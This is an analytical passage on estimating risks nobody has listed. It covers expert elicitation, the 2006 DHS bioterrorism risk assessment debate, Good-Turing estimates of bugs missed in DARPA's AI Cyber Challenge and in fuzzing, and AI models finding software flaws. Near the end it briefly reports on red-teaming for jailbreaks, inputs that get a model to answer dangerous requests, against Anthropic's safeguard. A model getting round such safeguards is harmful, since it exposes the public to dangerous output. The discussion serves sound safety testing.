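The theory also implies that the listed part of a risk estimate may be too high. When people judge more than two mutually exclusive possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100 per cent. Expertise does not remove this tendency. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, lawyers gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in more detail. An analyst who asks experts about twenty attack paths one at a time and adds up the answers may therefore overstate the listed risk while leaving out the unlisted risk. These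 errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The car experiments support part of this. When the psychologists split one branch into two, people blamed the same set of problems for about 30 per cent more failures. Adding detail inside a branch made little difference, and people could judge from a branch's name alone how troublesome it would look when fully described. This suggests that the most important choice in an elicitation is which categories get their own line on the form.

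The theory also does not fit all the later data. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100 and proposed an extension of the theory to explain them. An expert who gives an 80 per cent chance that the next attack will follow a listed path might not, if asked directly, give a 20 per cent chance that it will follow an unlisted one.

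### Asking people to think of the missing causes

If availability is to blame, it should help if people think about what the catch-all might contain before they estimate its probability. An experiment tested something close to this with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people. They judged the probability that the missing person in a fictional case was outside the search area, which is the catch-all category in a search plan. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave a higher probability than those who first broke down the possibilities inside it.

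So prompting can raise the estimate without making it more accurate. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a remote danger can make it seem more probable than the evidence justifies. They imagine an engineer who argues that a nuclear waste store is safe by going through all the unlikely ways it could leak. The audience leaves more worried because they had not realised there were so many. A panel that spends a morning inventing exotic attacks could overestimate the catch-all for the same reason.

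Prompting also helps only with the causes that people think of. Once an expert names a new attack path, it goes on the list, and the expert has as little basis as before for judging what the list still omits.

It might also help to ask for frequencies ("how many attacks out of 100?") instead of probabilities, since Tversky and Koehler report that spelling out the possibilities has a weaker effect on frequency judgments. But the participants in the car experiment were already dividing up 100 delays, and most of the share belonging to the omitted causes still disappeared.

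### One expert, two remainders

Some models of AI-assisted cyber attacks rely on experts for their numbers, so they can have the same problem. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often intruders will get into a company's network. The analyst has good data on stolen passwords and unpatched software, which together lead to 0.9 successful intrusions a year, and asks an expert what share of intrusions comes from anything else.

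The expert could receive one of two forms. The long form names three further attack paths, and the short form leaves them in the catch-all. Suppose the expert gives a path a fifth as much weight when the form doesn't name it, and otherwise weighs it the same on both forms. A fifth is slightly less than the mechanics' answers imply.

| Attack path | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 30% | 50% |
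| Unpatched software | 15% | 25% |
| Tampered software updates | 20% | not named |
| Contractors' laptops | 15% | not named |
| Bribed employees | 15% | not named |
| Everything else | 5% | 25% |

On the short form, the three unnamed paths keep a weight of 10 out of their original 50, which brings the catch-all to 15. The total weight is then 30 + 15 + 15 = 60, and the catch-all is 25 per cent of it.

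Both forms give an answer to the analyst's question. On the short form, 25 per cent of intrusions come from outside the two paths with good data. On the long form, the figure is 20 + 15 + 15 + 5 = 55 per cent. The analyst can turn each share into a yearly rate by dividing the known 0.9 by the share that the two known paths account for:

short form: 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 intrusions a year, of which 0.3 are unlisted

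long form: 0.9 / 0.45 = 2.0 intrusions a year, of which 1.1 are unlisted

The expert has learned nothing between the two forms, but the remainder has almost quadrupled. An analyst who used only one form could not tell this from the answer.

It wouldn't help much to ask the expert for a range. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, people gave ranges meant to have a 98 per cent chance of containing the true value, but 20 to 50 per cent of the true values fell outside them. In another test, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the right height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. The Reactor Safety Study set its ranges by the procedure that had produced such overconfidence in experiments, and the outside reviewers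 concluded in 1978 that its error bands were certainly too narrow.

The right factor for correcting an expert's number for "other attacks" depends on how much is missing from the list. The psychologists in the car experiment knew how much was missing because they had removed the branches themselves, but an analyst asks the expert because nobody knows. So although the catch-all in that experiment was too small by a factor of between 2 and 3.3, an analyst can't assume that doubling or tripling the expert's number would correct it.

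An analyst can at least repeat the experiment by giving half of the panel the full list of attack paths and the other half a shortened one. If the catch-all figure from the shortened list is much lower than the answers to the full list imply, the panel's estimate for the catch-all depends heavily on which list they see, and the analyst should give it little weight. Close agreement would be mildly encouraging. But the experiment only tests how well the experts allow for paths that the analyst already knows about. Checking the 5 per cent at the bottom of the full list would take a more complete list, which the analyst doesn't have.

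## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

The US government relied on expert judgements of this kind when it first tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. A presidential directive of April 2004 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide which defences to pay for first. DHS considered three methods and chose PRA. Battelle, a research contractor, did the work in nine months, and DHS sent the classified result to the White House in January 2006.

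DHS also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to check the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was so critical that DHS wrote a long rebuttal. Risk analysts were still arguing about the report in 2011.

### How the assessment ranked biological agents

The assessment covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered agent, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the review committee. Its event tree, shown in a diagram in the National Academies review, starts with how often terrorists initiate an attack, then branches according to the target and agent they select, whether they produce and release the agent, and whether anyone detects the attack. Separate models estimate the casualties at the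 end of each path.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation runs. Suppose that terrorists begin a biological attack once in 20 years. They choose a particular agent one time in ten, manage to produce it three times in ten, and release it before anyone stops them half the time. The frequency of that path is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00075 a year

If such a release causes 10,000 casualties on average, the path contributes 7.5 expected casualties a year. An agent's risk is the sum of the expected casualties from all the paths that involve it, and the analysts ranked the agents by risk.

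Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and the casualty models drew on a large literature. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) mentioned more than 2,800 articles on infectious disease and nearly 1,800 pages of electronic appendices. All this detail was about the 28 agents on the list, and none of it helps to estimate the risk from an agent that was left off.

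The analysts then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so the shares added up to 100 percent. The review committee objected that this hid the size of the risk. DHS answered that senior officials wanted only relative risks and that the division could easily be undone. But the undivided total would still have covered only the listed agents. Adding an unlisted agent as dangerous as all 28 together would have halved every share, but readers could not have detected its absence from the shares, because they add up to 100 percent whichever agents are included.

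The list included a single engineered agent as a test. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC*, a paper on the government's biodefence research centre written before the 2008 edition of the assessment, reports that DHS planned to add more. Until it did, one agent represented a category with no clear limits. Other advisers doubted that any list would be enough. Lemon, presenting a different National Research Council report, on globalisation and the life sciences, argued that no list should limit attention and that the range of threats would need frequent reassessment. Patrick Boyle, who helped write a later report on synthetic biology for the Department of Defense, told Axios in *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) that list-based methods were not enough to keep track of all possible agents.

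### What the review committee objected to

The committee's main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. Experts had to estimate how likely terrorists were to pick a given target or agent, much as they might estimate the chance of an earthquake. The committee thought the analysis should produce these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs.

Parnell and colleagues illustrate the complaint with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts asked in advance would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it using planes. Multiplying the two probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have produced a very small number, so the risk would have seemed insignificant.

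Multiplication gives each plot a low probability, as it should for a plot described in that much detail, and the total risk comes from adding up all the plots. The problem is that the attacker chooses with the damage in mind. Suppose he can attack any of ten targets, and that an attack on one would kill 10,000 people but on any other only 100. An expert who can't tell which he will pick gives each a 10 per cent chance and expects 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090 deaths. If the attacker knows which target is worst and wants to kill as many people as possible, the expected number of deaths is 10,000.

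DHS replied that terrorists don't know which attack would have the worst consequences. Even the US government, it said, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack after a decade of work on casualty models, so a model should use the consequences that terrorists expect, which are hard to discover. DHS added that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. In the example with ten targets, an analyst who did so would put more than 10 per cent on the worst target, and the estimate would fall between 1,090 and 10,000, depending on how much the attacker can find out.

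The committee proposed three techniques for calculating terrorists' choices as an output of the model. The first is a decision tree in which terrorists and the government both make decisions, while production and casualties remain uncertain. The second has three stages: the defender makes investments the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender uses what it bought to limit the damage. The third is a game theory model in which the consequences vary at random.

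All of these would probably better describe how terrorists choose among known options. But a model includes only the agents and targets that analysts have entered, so a missing agent can never come out as the attacker's best choice. The committee knew that the range of agents was growing, and its review warned that small groups, and even deranged individuals, now had access to bioengineering. Parnell and colleagues quote this warning but offer no way to estimate the risk from agents beyond the 28. Besides better models of terrorists, they ask for a senior technical panel and more consultation with the people who would use the results. Biologists on such a panel might well have suggested additions to the list.

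The committee also found the epidemic models more detailed than the data could support, and wanted the assessment to count economic, environmental and agricultural losses. According to DHS, the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", but the draft of the final report advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. DHS accepted most of the committee's conclusions and had already acted on several, but it rejected the advice against using the assessment and disputed the committee's reasons. It said that the committee had reviewed the wrong epidemic model, and that the 2006 assessment had used models of the criticised type for only six of the 28 agents. It also said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that this error had not affected the results. The National Research Council still maintained,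 when describing the published review, that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because DHS declassified only parts of the assessment.

DHS also ranked the agents by a simpler method, which confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. This suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the elaborate event tree. It is no evidence that the list of agents was complete, since two rankings of the same agents can agree perfectly while both omit an important one.

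### The case for ordinary probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of PRA. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, so he was partly defending his own work. They start from a common formula for terrorism risk:

risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C the loss from a successful attack.

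Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a degree of belief that depends on what someone knows, whether it concerns a pump or a terrorist. They also think numbers express probability more clearly than words. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a 65 per cent chance, but the State Department took it to mean something much lower. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

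They accept that terrorists adapt, so they say an analyst should estimate the probabilities given today's defences, and again when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and what engineers do. They concede that it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they recommend showing decision-makers the old and new estimates side by side.

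A later National Academies committee, in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), took a similar position on attacks against nuclear plants. It agreed that identifying attack scenarios and estimating their likelihoods was technically difficult, but judged that analysts could adapt established methods, for example by using event trees to explore the scenarios systematically.

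Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can assign a probability to a human decision, but it is harder to know whether that probability is accurate. They acknowledge that experts find it very difficult to give absolute probabilities, and suggest asking them which of two attacks is more likely. The answers help to divide a fixed budget among known threats, but not to decide how large the budget should be. Downes and Hobbs found that estimates for nuclear terrorism differ by up to a factor of a billion. Given this much disagreement about a known threat, a useful estimate seems unlikely for attacks that nobody has described.

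### What the attacker can find out

Gerald Brown, a member of the review committee, continued the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). The paper points out that an attacker may react to the assessment itself. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two because he expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because they look too hard. He carries out the middle one, so the attacks that experts thought most likely have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might trust the experts and choose whatever they rank as most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would prove correct.

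DHS could prevent this by keeping its results secret. Brown and Cox therefore give another example, in which the attacker never sees the assessment. He can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance, but not both. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan and reduce its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the toll of either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, which neither defence makes less likely, so the defences don't affect his choice.

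On present knowledge B is the better plan, so a simple PRA predicts B and recommends putting the whole budget there. But suppose that the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and then he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on A, which still succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

defending B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

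splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The split saves 36,000 more lives in expectation because it also protects against the fallback. If the attacker could not do this research, he would always choose B, and defending B alone would save more lives in expectation, 540,000 compared with 480,000 for the split.

This is a good argument against predicting the attacker's choice from what the defender knows now, but it is weaker against Ezell and colleagues' principle. The defender who arrives at 576,000 is also using probabilities conditional on present knowledge, which includes the fact that the attacker can investigate B. Brown and Cox say that an analyst can model the attacker's future information with a decision tree. So the two sides disagree more about whether analysts will do this modelling, and whether they know enough about the attacker to do it, than about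 what probability means.

Historical data don't always solve the problem. In another invented example, attackers have used method A 1,100 times with a success rate of 46 per cent, and method B 1,011 times with a success rate of 11 per cent. A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers know that they belong to two groups:

| Attackers | Success rate, method A | Success rate, method B |
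|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works about twice as well for both groups. It looks worse in the totals only because the elite have nearly always used A. If the defender makes A harder and the elite switch to B, their success rate nearly doubles. A real analyst couldn't be sure of the 91 per cent success rate from only 11 elite attacks by method B, but the example shows that a defender with a complete list of methods and an accurate record of attacks can still choose the wrong defence.

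### Choosing for the worst case

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn. The defender collects all the probabilities consistent with what he knows, which they call an uncertainty set. He works out the highest expected loss over that set for each possible action, then chooses the action for which that loss is lowest.

We can apply the rule to plans A and B by calculating expected deaths under three assumptions about the attacker's research. If he can investigate both plans and both would work, he prefers A.

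| Defence | No useful research | Can research B | Can research both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting has the best worst case, and the defender doesn't need to say how likely each assumption is. But if the attacker can't learn anything useful, splitting results in 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B.

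The table also shows that an attack is more likely to take place and succeed when the attacker can research both plans (72 per cent) than when he can't do any useful research (60 per cent). This casts doubt on one of Brown and Cox's own conclusions, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans because he then calls off attacks that would fail. He does attack less often, 72 per cent of the time instead of always, but every attack he makes succeeds.

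### A plan that only the attacker finds

In this example, the defender knows the options are A and B and is unsure only about their probabilities. Research can also turn up a new option. Brown and Cox mention that attackers may find attractive options that defenders have overlooked, but their example doesn't include one, so we can add an invented plan C that the defender has never thought of. If the attacker discovers C, he uses it, and it is certain to succeed and kill a million people. Defences at the places threatened by A and B don't protect against it.

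Suppose also that the defender could spend the same budget on emergency medical services that work anywhere and would cut the deaths from any successful attack to 400,000. The expected deaths are then as follows, assuming that the attacker can research B:

| Defence | Attacker knows only A and B | Attacker finds C |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 612,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All on B | 180,000 | 1,000,000 |
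| Split | 144,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emergency services | 288,000 | 400,000 |

Against the known plans, emergency services are twice as bad as the split, but they become the better choice if the attacker has more than about a 19 per cent chance of finding something like C. To use that threshold, the defender again needs a probability for the catch-all category of plans he can't describe.

Choosing for the worst case avoids the need for that probability, but only if the defender includes the missing plan in the analysis. If the set contains only different probabilities for A and B, the rule leads to the split, and the defender is as exposed to C as before. If he adds an entry for "some other plan", the worst case for the split rises to a million deaths, and the rule leads to emergency services instead. He can add this entry without knowing what the other plan is or how likely it is, but he has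 to assume a limit on how much damage it could do, and that emergency services would work against it. If C disabled the hospitals first, all four defences might have the same worst case, and the rule would not favour any of them.

The rule also recommends emergency services even if the chance of a plan like C is one in a million, although that choice leads to 144,000 more expected deaths whenever the attacker has only A and B. A defender who finds that unacceptable has to judge how likely C is, or split the budget between general and specific defences.

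Brown and Cox advise spending less effort on guessing where attackers will strike and more on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after damage. For an electricity grid, they argue, the important question is whether an attack could cause a widespread blackout, and answering it requires studying the grid as a whole. Military analysts already look for the worst attack that an enemy's capabilities would allow. Analysts could do the same for the grid by working out which substations would cause a blackout if they all failed together, without knowing whether the attacker would use explosives, a computer or a bribed employee. This method covers many attack paths that nobody has listed, but it depends on an assumption about the attacker's strength. If analysts assume that an attacker can disable three substations at once, their plans may fail against one who can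 disable four.

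## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the statistics of bugs not yet found

Nobody could check how many agents were missing from the bioterrorism list. A partial check is possible with software, because an organiser can plant flaws in a program, let others search for them, and count how many they miss. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge.

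The contest ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2025 final. They include contestants and organisers, so they had access to the full records. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for large language models. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing it.

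The organisers planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs.

### Estimating from planted flaws

Suppose that real flaws are exactly as easy to find as planted ones. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, so the 18 real flaws they found should be about 86 per cent of the real flaws that were there:

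real flaws in total ≈ 18 ÷ (54/63) = 21

On this estimate, they missed about 3. Even if the assumption is right, the estimate could easily be off by two in either direction by chance alone.

The counts are also unsettled. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws instead of 18. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to the software's maintainers and whose engineers reproduced all 27. But some were not security problems by the projects' own standards, and an automated testing service had already found one.

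The assumption matters more than the counts. Somebody had to think of each planted flaw, and the organisers made most of them by hand, modelling them on past bugs. This prevented the language models from relying on memorised answers, but it also made the planted flaws resemble bugs that people already know how to find. The organisers deliberately made most of the 21 planted flaws in three of the projects easy, to test how well the systems could patch them. A few planted backdoors were labelled "flag". Another 30 or so of the 63 flaws lay within a marked set of changes to the code, at most about 1,400 lines long, which narrowed the systems' search.

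Zhang and colleagues measured how easy the planted flaws were to find by using ordinary fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Without a language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contestants found 22 of the other 29, or 76 per cent.

Real flaws that are still undiscovered probably resemble those 29 more than the 34. The contest used projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. This fuzzing should already have exposed most of the easy flaws in projects that had been there for some time. The table shows how the estimate changes with the inputs.

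| Real flaws found | Assumed share of real flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (DARPA) | 54/63, all planted flaws | 21 | 3 |
| 18 (DARPA) | 54/70, the uncorrected count | 23 | 5 |
| 25 (Zhang and colleagues) | 54/63 | 29 | 4 |
| 27 (Woeste) | 54/63 | 31 or 32 | 4 or 5 |
| 18 (DARPA) | 22/29, planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed | 24 | 6 |
| 18 (DARPA) | 1/5, an invented figure | 90 | 72 |

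The last row is included because the contest did not rule it out. The organisers knew the detection rate for planted flaws because they knew how many they had planted, but nobody knows the rate for real flaws.

Misses also tend to come in groups. Both the contestants and plain fuzzing missed seven of the planted flaws. Two were behind encryption steps that the language models couldn't work through reliably, and most of the others were in a single test program for a PDF library, where one shallow fault kept stopping the search before it could go deeper. If an obstacle like that hides real flaws, it may hide a cluster of them, and the calculation doesn't allow for this.

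Generating the faults automatically avoids relying on the organisers' imagination. A tool makes thousands of small changes throughout a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the tester counts how many of these "mutants" the tests miss. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this gives the best available estimate of the defects left after testing. However, it claims only an ordinal measure, which can be used to rank tested programs but not to work out how many defects each has. The argument also starts from real faults small enough to be mutations, and some attacks combine several features of a program that are each harmless alone.

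All these methods count only flaws that the tester's tools would recognise. If a flaw lets one customer read another's records without causing any error, a search for crashes will miss it, and the estimated total of 21 will not include it.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Another method uses the record of flaws already found, rather than planted ones, to estimate how likely the next flaw found is to be of a new type.

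Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, explain that German naval operators had to choose three-letter sequences from a book at random, but tended to pick ones that others had already used, perhaps because the book fell open at the same page. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one he had seen before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953:

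chance that the next find is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of finds

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 successful attacks, and 40 types of attack appear only once in the record. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type is then about 40/1,000, or 4 per cent.

If we remove one of the 1,000 attacks from the record at random, its type will be missing from the other 999 only if it was one of the 40 singletons, so the chance is exactly 4 per cent. The next attack is in almost the same position relative to the full record, so the chance that its type is new is about 4 per cent.

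The company doesn't have to describe the missing types or even know how many there are. The method therefore gives the catch-all category a probability from data, which neither the expert panels nor Kaplan and Garrick's count of zero could do. McAllester and Schapire also proved an upper bound that holds however common or rare the different types are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of a new type, M, satisfies

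M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / m)

where G is the Good-Turing estimate and m the number of finds. For the company, G is 0.04 and m is 1,000. If we want 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term comes to 0.29, so the bound is 33 per cent.

This bound on the chance of an unlisted type is valid, but it is eight times the estimate. With 10,000 attacks and the same share of singletons, the bound would fall to 13 per cent, and the company would need about 850,000 attacks to bring it within one percentage point of the estimate. Later researchers improved the constants, as *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) notes. The typical error is also much smaller than the bound suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate as about 0.61/n for n finds. For 1,000 attacks, that means a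 typical error of no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

An error of 2.5 points is tolerable if the true figure is 4 per cent, but not if it is 0.1 per cent and the damage would be enormous. In that case we need the estimate to be within some factor of the true figure. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution of types, even with unlimited data, so the analyst has to assume something about how quickly the probabilities of rarer types fall.

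The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. One project in the AI Cyber Challenge, shadowsocks, contained five planted flaws that were the same mistake repeated at different places in one large function. If a searcher finds each flaw once, they add five singletons to the numerator when counted as five types, but none when counted as one type seen five times. A company that sorts its attacks into broad categories such as "stolen password" will have very few singletons and therefore a reassuringly low estimate, but only because a new trick for stealing passwords isn't counted as a new type.

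### Residual risk in fuzzing

The method requires the finds to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Real attacks rarely meet that condition, but simple forms of fuzzing do, since the computer generates every input in the same way. In *STADS* (2018), the software researcher Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of species, with each generated input as a sample.

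Testers most want an estimate when they have found nothing, and then there are no types of bug to count. Böhme's solution was to count the parts of the program that each input reaches. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the reasoning as a chain:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new things

Residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input either triggers an undiscovered bug or reaches code that no earlier input has reached. This chance is at least as high as the residual risk, so on average the estimate should err on the side of caution.

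The estimate can be very wrong. Lee and Böhme imagine a program in which most inputs take a short route through the code. After 99 runs, there are four singletons, or pieces of code that only one run has reached, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4 per cent. The 100th run takes a rare, long route and reaches about a thousand new pieces at once. This brings the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 1,021/100 = 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1.

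Their remedy is to count runs instead of pieces of code. Only 3 of the 100 runs reached something that no other run did, so the estimated chance of reaching new code is 3 per cent. They tested this method on eight real programs, and its median error in estimating that chance was a fifth of the Good-Turing error. Measured against the actual chance of finding a bug, its error was between 10 and 100 times smaller than Good-Turing's. A tester who relied on Good-Turing would mostly have wasted time, because it overestimated how much was left to find.

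The error can be more dangerous when the fuzzer learns. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it slightly to generate more inputs, so they get better at reaching the deeper parts of a program. The probability of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, but the standard formula assumes that it stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

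For example, suppose a bug has a one-in-a-billion chance of being triggered by each of the first million inputs. The fuzzer then happens to find an input that passes an important check, which raises the chance to one in a thousand for each later input. The million clean runs are excellent evidence about the earlier chance but almost none about the new one, so an estimate of the new chance that pools all the runs will be too low.

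Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators to deal with this bias. Lee and Böhme report that their estimator also outperforms Good-Turing with adaptive fuzzers, by up to a factor of ten. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examined a suggestion that the bias is smallest when the number of things seen once equals the number seen twice. In all this work, the researchers can record every step the fuzzer takes. A human attacker who learns from failed attempts causes the same bias, but the defender usually sees only a few of the attacker's attempts.

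### Damage, and attackers who change their method

New types make up 4 per cent of the company's attacks but may cause a very different share of the damage. Suppose that an attack of a known type costs $10,000, because the staff know what to do, and one of a new type costs $1 million. In 100 successful attacks, the 96 familiar ones cost $960,000 and the 4 new ones cost $4 million, which is 81 per cent of the total loss. The Good-Turing formula can't be used to estimate the $1 million, because it takes no account of what any attack does.

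Now suppose the company fixes every type of attack in its record. If the next 1,000 attackers are like the last 1,000, about 960 will try something that no longer works and about 40 will get in. The fixes have prevented 96 per cent of the successful attacks, but unlisted types now make up 100 per cent of those that still succeed, up from 4 per cent before.

If the other 960 switch methods instead of giving up, up to 1,000 will succeed. The company can't use the old record to predict where the number will fall between 40 and 1,000, because that record covers only what attackers did while the easy methods still worked. After the fixes, the company is sampling from a different population, so it has to start counting again.

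Fixing every known type of flaw is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding tools the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic tests. Between 38 and 46 per cent of those patches were wrong. Some only stopped the program from crashing on the route the tool had been shown, so an attacker could reach the same flaw by another route while the defender's list showed it as fixed. The contest's more accurate systems still got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. However, some systems reduced the risk from unlisted flaws by recognising the repeated mistake in shadowsocks and repairing all five instances, including ones they had never managed to trigger.

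### A searcher with different abilities

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a fuzzing estimate applies to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and uses a fuzzer that is no more efficient than the tester's. Even a perfectly accurate estimate for that attacker can be useless for one who searches in another way.

A flaw might appear only when eight bytes of the input have one particular value. A fuzzer that picks those bytes at random has about one chance in 18 billion billion of triggering it with each input. At a million inputs a second, it would need more than 500,000 years on average, so the residual risk for that fuzzer is close to zero. But someone who reads the source code may see the value and trigger the flaw on the first attempt.

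The AI Cyber Challenge provides some evidence that language models make this kind of difference. Plain fuzzing found only 4 of the 23 planted Java flaws, and the contestants found another 14. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models, which could work out from the code what format an input needed, or how to get it past a filter or through a compression step. They did not run the systems without the models, so they can't say exactly how much the models contributed.

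These bug-finding systems have also improved quickly. DARPA (2024) reported that they found 22 planted flaws and one real one at the semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA, they found 37 per cent of the planted flaws then and 86 per cent a year later, although the flaws were not the same. Since the final, according to Woeste, the contestant FuzzingBrain has used its system to find 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them.

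A stronger test came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call it a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

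Many of these flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest that Anthropic reported was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that every fuzzer and every human reviewer of the code had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

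Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that the company had not yet said how many of the thousands of flaws it had validated. The OpenBSD flaw is better established, since developers have patched it. Somebody may also have found one of these flaws years earlier and kept quiet, which a public record would not show.

This does not prove the fuzzing estimates wrong, because Anthropic did not compare its findings with an earlier estimate of the residual risk in FFmpeg, and a low estimate would have applied only to attackers with similar fuzzers. But people were mistaken if they took years of clean fuzzing as evidence that FFmpeg had few flaws left for anyone to find. The flaw was just as dangerous in 2025 as in 2026, but the chance that a searcher would find it had changed.

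The Good-Turing method might still be useful with a searcher like Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. If the runs were independent and used the same instructions, they would fit the method's assumptions better than an adaptive fuzzer's runs do. Anthropic could count the runs that produced a flaw no other run had found, and divide by a thousand to estimate the chance that one more run would find something new. That would help OpenBSD's developers judge how much an attacker with the same model and a similar budget could still find. They would need a new estimate for the next model, which they could make only after somebody had access to that model.

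## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: what a long test without a break shows

Companies that offer language models to the public also have to judge how much a search has missed. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer anyway. Before announcing a new safeguard in February 2025, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks against a prototype. They spent thousands of hours without finding a complete one. Anthropic then opened the search to the public, and somebody found one within a week.

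### The filters

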